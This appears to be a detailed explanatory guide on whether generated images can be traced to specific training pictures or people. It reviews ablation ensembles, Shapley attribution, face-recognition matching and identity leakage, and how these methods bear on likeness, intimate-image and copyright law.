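- Repeat the unlearning with different noise, step sizes and numbers of steps. AbU needed very different settings on different models, so the first expert should be able to justify the ones they chose.

Finally, the expert can test symmetry directly on a model small enough to retrain. They can fine-tune the same base model on a few dozen portraits, generate some outputs, and use unlearning to score each portrait. They can then repeat the fine-tuning with each portrait left out, using enough repeat runs to measure the random variation, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings disagree, the first expert has little reason to trust unlearning scores on a model too large to retrain.

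## Whether one image, artist or person can be responsible in a large model

An attribution method ranks training pictures, so some picture always comes first, even if removing it would change nothing. Dai and Gifford, whose two artworks showed that an output can resemble a painting without depending on it, tested whether outputs depend on any single source. They reported in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 that once a model has enough training data, its outputs often stay nearly the same whichever image, person or artist they remove. The evidence is good for the models they built, but much weaker for a particular disputed picture from a commercial generator.

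### A model with removable parts

An ordinary model must be retrained once for every unit tested. Dai and Gifford avoided this with a diffusion ensemble, a set of separate networks that each learn from a different part of the data. At each step of generation, the ensemble averages the networks' noise predictions. To remove a unit, which they call ablation, they switch off every network that trained on it, then generate again from the same noise and prompt.

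A code determines which networks see which unit. Here is one for four networks and six units, with each unit going to two networks:

| Unit | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Removing A switches off networks 1 and 2. Networks 3 and 4 were not trained on A, but between them they were trained on all five other units. The same is true for any unit removed, because each unit goes to a different pair of networks. If the four networks predict noise of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 for a pixel, the full ensemble uses 0.55 and the ensemble without A uses 0.60.

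*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 22 networks, each trained on about half the data, for most ensembles. With 11 networks per unit, this allows 705,432 different units. By a standard measure of image quality, the ensembles did about as well as ordinary models, though their pictures were blurrier when the training set was small.

Gifford calls this the first exact method for deleting data on a large scale, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). The deletion is exact because the remaining networks never trained on the deleted unit. It may be incomplete for the art ensembles and some of the face ensembles in the 2024 version, because they worked on pictures compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which could have learned from the deleted pictures. The researchers trained other face ensembles with their own autoencoder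 to avoid this overlap.

Ablating a unit also leaves fewer networks to produce the output. In the example, removing A leaves F with both its networks and the other four units with one each. Some of the change in the output may therefore come from losing half the networks rather than from losing A. This should make outputs look more dependent on single units than they are, so it can't explain why the researchers found so little dependence in large models. It could explain part of the trend, though, because networks trained on different halves of a large dataset agree more closely than networks trained on halves of a small one.

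### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed each unit in turn and measured how far the new version was from the original. The largest distance is the counterfactual radius. If removing units A to F one at a time changes a picture by 2, 1, 9, 3, 1 and 2, its radius is 9, and it depends most on unit C. A radius close to zero means no single unit mattered much.

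The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs, celebrity faces and art. They generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and averaged the radii. The average fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

$$r \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $r$ is the average radius, $N$ is the number of training images, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. If $b$ were 0.25, for example, 16 times as much data would halve the radius. On a logarithmic scale, training-set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when the researchers measured pixel distance, and 59% when they compared embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The remaining variation presumably depends partly on what the images show.

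The unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every image of one person in six, and every image by one artist in two. For each kind of unit, radii were significantly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. The result for artists is the least secure because it compares only two ensembles. One was trained on 1,336 museum portraits by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 paintings by 2,108 artists (the count given in the 2024 version). These collections differ in subject as well as size, so size may not be the only reason for the difference in radii.

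In an ensemble trained on digits with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 outputs had a radius of exactly zero, meaning they did not change at all. According to the 2024 version, the researchers divided 59,984 digits into 190 random groups and trained each of 20 networks on about a tenth of the data. Removing a group of about 316 digits therefore switched off only about two networks, whereas a removal in the other ensembles switched off about half. The 14 digits prove that an output can be independent of each individual unit, but such outputs were rare even in this ensemble.

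### Other explanations for the trend

Dai and Gifford tested several other reasons why the radius might fall:

| Possible explanation | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation itself produces the effect | Training 1,282 ordinary models of digits, including one without each image | 256 and 1,024 |
| One unit is a smaller share of a larger set | Always removing one of 96 random groups of digits | 256 to 8,192 |
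| Models see each picture fewer times when the set is large | Using the same number of passes for both sets of celebrity faces | 10,627 and 162,770 |
| The effect disappears when users give prompts | Training text-prompted ensembles on celebrity faces | 712 to 162,770 |

The radius fell significantly in every test, and also when the researchers used two other measures of image similarity. In the test with 96 groups, removing about 85 of 8,192 digits changed the outputs less than removing two or three of 256, although the share removed was about the same. Extra data therefore made the outputs less sensitive to removals in a way that the shrinking size of each unit can't explain.

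### How often the closest match is wrong

The same ensembles can test attribution by resemblance. For each output, Dai and Gifford found the closest training picture, then regenerated the output without the unit that picture belonged to. If the new output was still closest to the removed unit, they counted the attribution as false, because the match could not have depended on training with that unit.

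Some matches change whatever the researchers remove, so they also removed a random other unit. Let $p_1$ be the share of matches that survive removal of the matched unit, and $p_2$ the share that survive removal of a random one. The false attribution rate is

$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{0.72}{0.90}=0.80$$

In this made-up example, 72 of 100 matches remain after the matched unit is removed. Removing an irrelevant unit would have left only 90, so an estimated 80% (72/90) of the attributions are false. With 100 outputs, the number the researchers used for each of their 24 ensembles, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 100%.

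Dividing by $p_2$ assumes that chance disturbs true and false matches equally often, but a false match might be easier to disturb because several other pictures are nearly as close. If false matches survived an irrelevant removal only 80% of the time, the correct rate would be 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 90%. If false matches were more stable than true ones, the formula would overstate the rate.

In long series of ensembles trained on pictures of digits and clothing, with 1,024 outputs from each, the false attribution rate rose almost steadily as the training set grew. It rose at different speeds for digits and clothing, so no single rate applies to every model of a given size. Paul Melcher, a picture-licensing specialist, writes in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* that the rate rises towards 1.0, and he advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance.

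That advice goes too far, because the test assigns every output to its nearest training picture, however little they have in common. It therefore counts many matches that no competent examiner would report. The rate of false attributions could be much lower for near-identical pictures. A false attribution also means only that the match would have occurred without that particular unit. If a duplicate of the copied photograph remained in the training data, the test could label even an obvious copy a false attribution.

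### From 162,770 images to a billion

The 2024 version extends the fitted line to 100 million training images and predicts a radius of about 7, which the researchers judge imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 1.6% per value. But the training sets they tested span a factor of only about 640 in size, and 100 million images is about 600 times the largest of them. A billion is about 6,000 times the largest.

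The fit also depended on how image difference was measured. In the 2024 version, the trend was not statistically significant for two of the five measures. The published study found a significant trend on all four measures it used. This result supports the direction of the effect more than any exact prediction for a billion images.

The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Dai and Gifford suggest that influence fades because many training pictures contain the same features, so the others can make up for any one that is missing. Their largest training set contains only celebrity faces, which have much in common. A billion pictures from the web may include a million of piers but only 20 of Ana Reyes. If the prompt contains her name, the output may depend mostly on those 20, however many other pictures the company used.

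The main person-level tests generated faces without prompts, so they did not cover this case and provide only limited evidence about identifying a real person in an output. The text-prompted test came closer, but its relevance depends on whether any prompt named a person, because a prompt like "a smiling woman" could draw on thousands of similar faces. An expert who relies on that test should check the wording of the prompts in the study's supplement and the published peer-review file.

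Averages can also hide influence. If 3% of a model's outputs depended heavily on one unit, a random sample of 25 would include none of them nearly half the time. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model trained on a vast dataset can still produce an attributable picture, and cite near-copies appearing at a rate of about one in a million. People complain about outputs that look like their own work, so disputed pictures are not a random sample, and an average is weak evidence about any one of them.

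Another difficulty is that an ensemble may copy less than an ordinary model does. If the networks trained on Reyes's portrait have memorised it, averaging their predictions with those of networks not trained on it will weaken the copy. Ensembles trained on small datasets made blurrier pictures than single models did, which suggests that averaging can have visible effects.

Retraining ordinary models avoids this problem, but the researchers did so only on small sets of tiny pictures of digits and clothing. The 2024 version includes another comparison, which used 384 training images. For each of 1,024 outputs, Dai and Gifford checked whether any of the eight images whose removal mattered most were also among the eight that looked most like the output. The two groups overlapped for 272 outputs with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods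 agree with visual similarity about equally often, but they may not pick out the same images.

The study is a good reason to doubt that any one photograph made a visible difference to an ordinary output of a large base model when that output has no close match in the training data. A claimant who says otherwise needs evidence about that particular output. The study is much less relevant to a near-copy, a prompt with a rare name or a model fine-tuned on 20 portraits.

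### When either of two pictures would have been enough

If the training set contains both Reyes's portrait and a fan site's copy of it, and either alone would have been enough for the model to produce the disputed output, leave-one-out attributes the output to neither.

Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. If two fires reach a house at the same moment and each is enough to burn it down, the house would still have burned down if either fire had been absent, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed. Dai and Gifford base their definition on a counterfactual account of causation, citing the philosopher David Lewis, and overdetermination is a well-known difficulty for such accounts.

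Dai argues, as MIT reports it, that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". This is right if affecting the output means being necessary for it. Dai then extends the argument to every piece of data in turn, but this shows only that no single piece was necessary, and the output may still depend entirely on the portrait and its copy together.

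Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that an output might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. That example is not in the main text of the article. If it happened, the model must have learned the resemblance from something else, such as imitations or reproductions under other names. Kaptur makes the same point about famous paintings, which survive in other copies after ablation removes a file. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai also accepts that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could still generate something like it from traces elsewhere in the data.

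This affects even the exception for memorised pictures. The images that models copy tend to have many near-duplicates in the training set, so removing one file would probably leave the copy intact. A nearly perfect copy could then have a tiny counterfactual radius if the units are single files. Dai and Gifford propose that a developer could guarantee unattributable outputs by generating pictures until one has a low enough radius. This guarantee would be weak if the units were single files, because a near-copy of a widely reposted photograph could pass.

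An examiner should therefore use an embedding search to find all copies, crops and close reproductions of a work, and treat them and the work as one unit. Dai and Gifford think that removing duplicates before training, which is usually done to reduce memorisation, might also make outputs easier to attribute.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, handles overdetermination differently. It considers every possible subset of the other contributors and averages how much difference a contributor makes when added to each. Lu and colleagues give the value for contributor $i$ in essentially this form:

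$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, $S$ is a subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result of training on $S$. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the subsets of the same size as $S$, so each size carries equal weight.

For the portrait and its copy, let $v$ be 1 if the model produces the disputed picture and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the portrait to an empty training set raises $v$ from 0 to 1. Adding it when the copy is already there leaves $v$ at 1. The portrait's value is the average of these two changes, ½ × (1 + 0) = ½, and the copy's value is also ½.

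This fixes the zeros, but it may not help the photographer much. If any one of 2,000 pier photographs would have been enough, each gets a share of 1/2,000. The division also doesn't account for who made each image. If the training set contained the portrait and two fan-site copies, the portrait's share would fall to a third, even though the fan sites contributed nothing original. Counting all three files as one unit avoids this, but someone has to choose to do that before the calculation starts.

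### Attribution to groups

Large groups of training pictures can matter a great deal even when single pictures do not. Wang and colleagues found this when they removed the 500 photographs that their unlearning method ranked highest. Dai and Gifford use this difference to explain why attribution methods do well in published tests, which usually remove large groups, even though single pictures rarely matter in large models.

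Dai and Gifford do not rule out attribution to groups. The 2024 version lists as a limitation that they never removed several sources at once. They note that, at the extreme, an examiner could treat the whole training set as a single unit, and every output would then depend on it. Dai makes the same concession to Yavuz about artists, saying that the model wouldn't exist if all of them withdrew their work. Nobody has established how large a group must be before removing it reliably changes an output, and the size probably varies with the subject.

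Shapley values can divide credit among the members of a group, but the number of subsets doubles with each new contributor. For the 258 artists in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, an exact calculation would require about 2^258 training runs. Their method, SurrogateSHAP, uses two shortcuts:

1. It samples several hundred subsets of contributors. Instead of training a model on each subset, it uses the full model to generate pictures from only those prompts that name contributors in the subset. It then scores the pictures for some overall property, such as average aesthetic quality.
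2. It fits a model made of decision trees to predict that score from the list of contributors, and calculates the Shapley values from the trees.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings by Post-Impressionist artists. Scoring a subset took 11 minutes, while fine-tuning on it took 129 minutes. For the 700 subsets they used, scoring took about five days of computing instead of the two months that fine-tuning would have taken.

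The resulting scores predicted the effect of training on random halves of the artists with a linear datamodelling score of 0.39. Leave-one-out scored about zero, which fits Dai and Gifford's finding that removing one contributor at a time reveals little. Fine-tuning again without the top-ranked 20% of the artists lowered the average aesthetic score by 7.7%. In a similar experiment with 100 fashion brands and FLUX, the same method scored 0.32 for predicting the variety of the generated pictures, and leave-one-out scored −0.04.

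SurrogateSHAP measures contributions to a model's overall behaviour, not to one output. Lu and colleagues also used it on a model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. The model's pictures showed a spurious link between sex and melanoma, and SurrogateSHAP identified the hospital that contributed most to it. Such a result could help with an audit, or with dividing royalties from a model as a whole.

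The first shortcut would not help trace the picture of the woman on the pier. It assumes that a model trained on fewer contributors would respond to their names much as the full model does. For a single prompt, it would give all the credit to whoever the prompt names, whether or not their pictures influenced the result, and it could not credit anyone if the prompt named no contributor.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) traces single outputs to groups of training images. It unlearns each group from the full model to approximate a model trained without that group, then compares how probable the disputed output is before and after. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. Both there and on artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, it identified the main contributing group more reliably than similarity, gradient scores or methods that unlearn individual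 images.

The most useful groups to test for Reyes's photographer are all copies of the portrait, then the photographer's whole portfolio, then every photograph of Reyes.

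## Showing that an output depicts or derives from a real person

A picture depicts Ana Reyes if people who know her would recognise her in it. It derives from her if pictures of her affected it, whether through the model's original training, a fine-tuned add-on or a photo the user uploaded with the prompt. Laws about a person's image mostly require depiction, while training-data attribution is used to investigate derivation. A claimant should find out which one the case requires before paying for attribution.

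### How depicting and deriving come apart

Suppose someone prompts a model for "a woman in a yellow raincoat" and the generated face happens to look just like Reyes's. Her friends would recognise her, even if the training data contained no pictures of her.

If the prompt names Reyes but the model has not learned her face, it will generate one guided by the sex and ancestry her name suggests. The user meant the picture to show Reyes, but it may not look like her or derive from photographs of her.

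A model may also combine features it learned from many people into one face, which derives slightly from each of them but depicts none of them.

If someone puts Reyes's face on another woman's body, the picture derives from both women, but most viewers would recognise only Reyes. In *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, the law firm C.A. Goldberg considers it unclear whether that US law, which covers intimate images, protects the woman whose body was used.

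Even when an image both depicts and derives from a real person, the training data may be irrelevant. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which high school students took public photographs from two classmates' social media profiles and used AI tools to turn them into fake explicit images. The classmates' faces came from the uploaded photographs, so searching the training set would not have identified their source.

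### Comparing a generated face with a real one

Face recognition software turns each face into an embedding, measures the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) uses a false match rate of 0.1%, following the EU border agency's guidelines for automated passport gates.

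Chance matches add up in a search of many faces, just as they do in a search of many pictures. For photographs of $N$ people and a false match rate of $f$, the expected number of chance matches and the probability of at least one are

$$E=Nf\qquad P=1-(1-f)^N$$

The table shows the results for a million people with one photograph each, assuming that chance matches occur independently.

| False match rate | Expected chance matches | Probability of at least one |
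|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

At 0.1%, even if the picture shows Reyes and the software finds her, she will be one of about 1,001 names on the list.

Comparing the picture only with Reyes avoids this problem, unless she came forward because she noticed the resemblance. If a million people saw a picture online, about 1,000 of them would match it by chance at the same threshold, and the person who complains may be one of them. The examiner should ask how she found the picture and whether independent evidence connects it to her, such as the prompt, a visible scar or the user's acquaintance with her.

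The advertised false match rate may also be wrong for the faces in dispute. A rate measured on random pairs will usually be too low for two women of the same age and ancestry. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the thresholds of five recognition programs to give a 0.1% false match rate on a standard set of photographs. They compared DCFace, a set of generated faces, with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that DCFace's developers had not used. One program matched 0.2% of the generated faces to someone in CelebA, and another matched 99.4%. An expert should therefore use several programs and test each on pictures like the disputed one.

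According to *MYSTIQUE* (2026), face recognition programs can miss fine detail in generated faces because their training makes them tolerant of poor image quality, and they are not very sensitive to face shape. They also give higher likeness scores to images from generators trained against the same program. If the maker of an add-on used one recognition program to improve the likeness, the examiner should use a different one to measure it.

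Editing lowers the score too. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) measured how well current generators keep a person's face from a supplied photograph. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the average similarity to the real person fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits. The average was 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height and about 0.71 for larger ones. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, but these measurements concern other companies' models and are unsurprising. A picture with a low score may therefore still have begun as a photograph of Reyes.

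Thresholds also differ between programs. One program that Borsukiewicz and colleagues used reports a match at a score of only 0.23. Scores from different programs aren't comparable, so an expert should give the program's threshold and false match rate with the score.

### Whether people would recognise her

Most laws require something closer to recognition by people than to a software score, and the two agree only partly. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked online workers to rate how closely pictures generated from 100 celebrities' names resembled the celebrities' photographs. The correlation between the ratings and the software's scores was 0.56 overall. It was 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and it was lower for women than for men. These figures are rough because each group had so few people, but they are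 reason enough to test the software on people like the claimant.

The raters in that study were mostly looking at strangers. Ren and colleagues argue that strangers can judge whether two pictures look alike, but may miss the small features that friends use to recognise someone. They limited their own preference study to the person shown and people who knew that person personally.

Friends who know about the dispute may see what they expect to see. A fairer test would be to mix the disputed picture with generated pictures of similar women, show them to people who know Reyes, and ask whether they recognise anyone, without mentioning her name. The pictures should leave out the raincoat and the pier, in case the witnesses remember the original portrait.

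### Identity leakage from training faces

Researchers have studied derivation most directly in synthetic face datasets, which developers generate to train recognition software without photographs of real people. If a generated face too closely resembles someone in the generator's training set, that person's identity has leaked.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) searched for leaked training images in six datasets of generated faces. They compared every generated face with every face in the generator's training set and examined the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. All six contained faces that several observers unanimously judged to match a training photograph. One of the six datasets was DCFace, whose developers had already tried to remove faces too similar to the training data.

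The study also reports that almost every generated face had a training face above the matching threshold, at a false match rate of 0.01%. But some of the generators were trained on 494,000 photographs, so at that rate each of their generated faces should match about 49 photographs by chance. The observers rejected many high-scoring pairs. Some of the pictures contained no face, some pairs did not look like the same person, and others showed young children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart.

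Borsukiewicz and colleagues confirmed that such counts are misleading. In each of the nine synthetic datasets they examined, nearly all the faces matched someone in two large photograph collections, even when the developers had used neither collection. They call this phantom leakage.

Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, compares two kinds of closest match. For each generated face, they record its similarity to the closest real face. For each real face, they record its similarity to the closest face of a different real person. The score is

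$$SO=100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

where $f_S$ is the distribution of the generated faces' best scores and $F_R(x)$ is the share of the real faces' best scores that fall below $x$. If four real faces have best scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a generated face with a best score of 0.55 beats three of the four and contributes 75. An average of 50 means that generated faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and a higher average suggests leakage.

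When the researchers combined all the pictures of each person into one average embedding, three datasets scored above 50 against a collection that their developers had used:

| Synthetic dataset | Real photographs | Score by person | Score by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 26.1 |

So the generated faces resembled real people more closely than the generated pictures resembled specific real photographs. A search for matching pictures could miss this kind of derivation.

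CemiFace's result is the most useful for a dispute because an examiner who searched only the generator's training set would have missed the main source. CemiFace scored only 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace, the collection its generator had trained on. It matched strongly with WebFace4M, which the developers had used to specify whose face the generator should draw. Five of the 55 pictures of each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photographs. The score by person was still 89 after those copies were removed.

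Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each generated face. Each set of ten usually showed six to eight different people, and in most of the datasets one person dominated the set for fewer than 5% of the faces. The researchers infer that most generated faces draw on several people, but they didn't retrain the generators without those people, so the photographs are evidence that a generated face resembles them, not that it derives from them.

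Image generators don't always leak the faces they were trained on. *FaceKit* (2026) describes a generator trained on photographs of patients with rare diseases. With each of three recognition programs, its faces appeared to match a training patient no more often than real photographs of other patients with the same syndrome did. An expert could use the same comparison for Reyes by checking how often photographs of other women of similar age and appearance match her as closely as the disputed picture does.

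### When the prompt names the person

General image models can draw famous people by name, but most people don't appear in the training data often enough for this to work. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures of a person a model needs. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, estimated how many training pictures showed each one, and generated 1,000 pictures per person with versions of Stable Diffusion. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and looked for the point at which the likeness suddenly improved.

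| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

If a training set contained only 20 photographs of Reyes, a model of this kind probably wouldn't have learned to generate her likeness from her name. But because the thresholds are averages, a company can't use them to prove that its model can't generate a particular person's face. Verma and colleagues compared different people instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of one person. They also assumed that every picture of a person is equally useful for training, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training pictures but was alone in only six, and the model generated poor likenesses of her.

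Counting a person's pictures in the training data is also difficult, because they may appear under different names. The model drew the actor Thandiwe Newton well, seemingly from only 172 pictures, but the researchers then found another 12,177 under her earlier professional name, Thandie Newton. An examiner who counts pictures of Reyes should therefore also search for her maiden name, nicknames and misspellings. A model can also memorise a single photograph of a named person, as the extracted picture of Ann Graham Lotz shows.

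Alper and colleagues developed a test for whether a model knows a named face that requires no photographs of the person and no access to the training data. They generate four pictures from the name and measure how much the faces vary:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of pictures, $e_i$ is the embedding of each face and $\bar e$ is their average. If two pictures have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.8, 0.4) and $\delta$ is 0.2. Identical faces would give 0. A model that has learned a person's face should generate much the same face each time. That face should also differ from those it generates for other names, which the test measures with a second score.

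The researchers tried the test on 1,269 public figures and on altered versions of their names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The AUC, here the chance that a real name scores as more familiar than an altered one, was 0.86 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.77 to 0.79 for three other models. For the more famous half of the names, Stable Diffusion XL reached 0.95. Two of the other models belong to the Flux family, which often invented a face for a celebrity whom Stable Diffusion XL could draw, so a result from one generator is weak evidence about another.

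A name can produce a resemblance by itself. If the model draws a dark-haired woman for "Ana Reyes", she may look somewhat like Reyes only because the model associates the name with that appearance. To test this, the examiner should generate many pictures from her name and from similar ones, such as "Anna Reyer", and compare all of them with her photographs. If only her own name consistently produces her face, the model almost certainly learned it from pictures connected with that name. If she shares the name with someone famous, the examiner also has to check whose face it is.

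Such a result shows derivation without any attribution scores, though only from photographs of her as a group.

### Models fine-tuned on one person

The case for derivation is strongest when someone has fine-tuned a model on photographs of the claimant. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of those in a detailed sample were women. A person can make such a model from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes.

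People who make a model to depict a particular person often reveal that purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found that most of these models carried the person's name, while some used the name of a character the person had played, such as Walter White for Bryan Cranston. Tags and descriptions gave further clues. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures, so they counted models by their purpose without testing how well they worked.

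Some training programs record the base model, the number of pictures, the folder names and the most common caption words in the fine-tuned model's file, although anyone can edit or delete this information. The captions often include a trigger word, an unusual word that makes the model depict the person when a user puts it in a prompt. If the information is missing, Wu and colleagues, who developed the extraction method FineXtract, found that an examiner can partly recover the captions by comparing the base and fine-tuned weights.

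The examiner can then test the model itself:

1. Generate pictures with the add-on switched off and on, using the same prompts and seeds.
2. Repeat with the trigger word removed, and with another made-up word in its place.
3. Compare the faces with photographs of Reyes and of women who look like her, using more than one recognition program.
4. Look for details that the prompts don't mention, such as a particular pair of earrings or the same wallpaper behind her.

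If Reyes's face appears only when the add-on is on, and most reliably with the trigger word, the add-on supplied the likeness. Its maker could still have used pictures of a lookalike, or generated pictures of Reyes, instead of photographs of her. A recovered training picture or a distinctive background detail could show which were used.

A failed extraction would be only weak evidence against her, partly because the add-on's maker can make extraction harder. In one test, randomly altering the training pictures before each use reduced the share that FineXtract recovered from 35% to 3%, but it also made the pictures the model generated largely unusable.

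An examiner who has the training photographs can also retrain the add-on without a particular portrait to see whether the output changes. But in a general model, removing every photograph of one person may barely change a generated face, as Dai and Gifford found for large training sets.

### What each law requires

| Claim | What the claimant or prosecutor must show about the person | Is training-data attribution needed? |
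|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | The person appears, and a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is displayed | No |
| US federal law, person under 18 when the picture was made | The person is recognisable | No |
| US federal law, person already an adult by then | The person is recognisable, and an image of them as a minor went into making the picture | Only if nothing else proves that use |
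| Rights in likeness | Someone used the person's likeness without consent | No |
| European data protection, the output | The picture relates to an identifiable person | No |
| European data protection, the training | The company processed the person's data | No, but presence must be proved |
| European data protection, the model | Someone could obtain the person's data from the model | No, but extraction tests help |

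The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. The picture must display the person's "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic". If the picture was generated, a reasonable person must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The Act covers pictures made with AI or any other technology, and doesn't require proof of which photographs the software learned from.

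Evidence of derivation can still help prove the rest of the offence. A defendant might say the woman in the picture only happens to look like Reyes. If the record shows her name in the prompt, her photograph among the uploads or an add-on trained on her, that defence becomes hard to believe. Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports that the first conviction came in April 2026, in an Ohio case involving pictures made with AI.

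Someone who only wants the picture taken down needs even less. The Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove it after a valid request. The request must identify the picture and include a signature, contact details and a statement that the person did not consent.

Derivation from a real child's image can decide a case under one definition in the federal law on child abuse imagery, that of an "identifiable minor". Under 18 U.S.C. § 2256, the person must be "recognizable as an actual person" and must either have been under 18 when the picture was made or be someone "whose image as a minor was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove who the person is.

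If the person was under 18 when the picture was made, the prosecutor only has to show that they are recognisable, and the picture's source is irrelevant. If they had already turned 18, the prosecutor must also show that an image of them as a child was used to make it. An uploaded childhood photograph is the clearest proof, and a fine-tuning set containing such photographs is also strong evidence. If the only link is that childhood photographs were among billions of training pictures, the prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that training counts as use "in creating" this picture. Attribution might then matter, but it provides only weak evidence about single outputs of large models.

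The same section covers computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take to show an actual minor. This provision requires neither a recognisable person nor a source photograph. As the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that an earlier version was unconstitutional to the extent that it banned pictures made without actual minors. Congress narrowed the wording in 2003. Proof that a picture shows or used a real child therefore makes a prosecution less open to constitutional challenge.

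In the United States, rights in a person's likeness come mainly from state law. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code, for example, concerns the knowing use of someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness for commercial purposes without consent. A company that puts a recognisable generated picture of Reyes in an advertisement can't avoid liability by showing that its model never trained on pictures of her.

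Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers people who distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness without authorisation. An add-on named after Reyes fits that description far better than a general image generator does. The file's name, captions and test outputs are relevant evidence of the tool's purpose.

**European data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recognisable picture presented as Reyes is her personal data, however the model produced it. If she objects instead to the use of her photographs in training, she has to show that the company had them, but not that any particular output depends on them.

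Whether the model itself contains Reyes's personal data is a separate question. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a regulator must find an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract training data about individuals from it and that users could obtain such data through their prompts. The regulator has to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, so one failed prompt would be poor evidence of anonymity. If prompts with Reyes's name reliably produced her face, or the model produced a near-copy of her portrait, that would be evidence against anonymity.

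The Board does not consider models anonymous if they are designed to reproduce personal data from their training. Its example is a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate their voice. A model fine-tuned on photographs of Reyes to reproduce her face is closely comparable.

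## What attribution can prove in a copyright claim

Laws about likeness depend mostly on what a picture shows, but copyright also depends on where it came from. If two photographers independently take nearly identical pictures of a woman on a pier, neither has infringed the other's copyright. Ana Reyes's photographer would therefore have to prove that the disputed output resembles the portrait because of copying. Attribution can help prove this, but it addresses only part of a copyright claim, and the company can use it too.

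### How claimants prove copying in US law

A claimant who owns a valid copyright must also prove copying in fact, meaning that the defendant took material from the work. The claimant must then show that the defendant took enough of the work's protected expression to infringe, which courts usually call substantial similarity.

Direct evidence of copying is uncommon. For a generated picture, the best example would be a log showing that the user uploaded the claimant's portrait with the prompt. Without such evidence, claimants rely on inference, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works have similarities that would be unlikely without copying.

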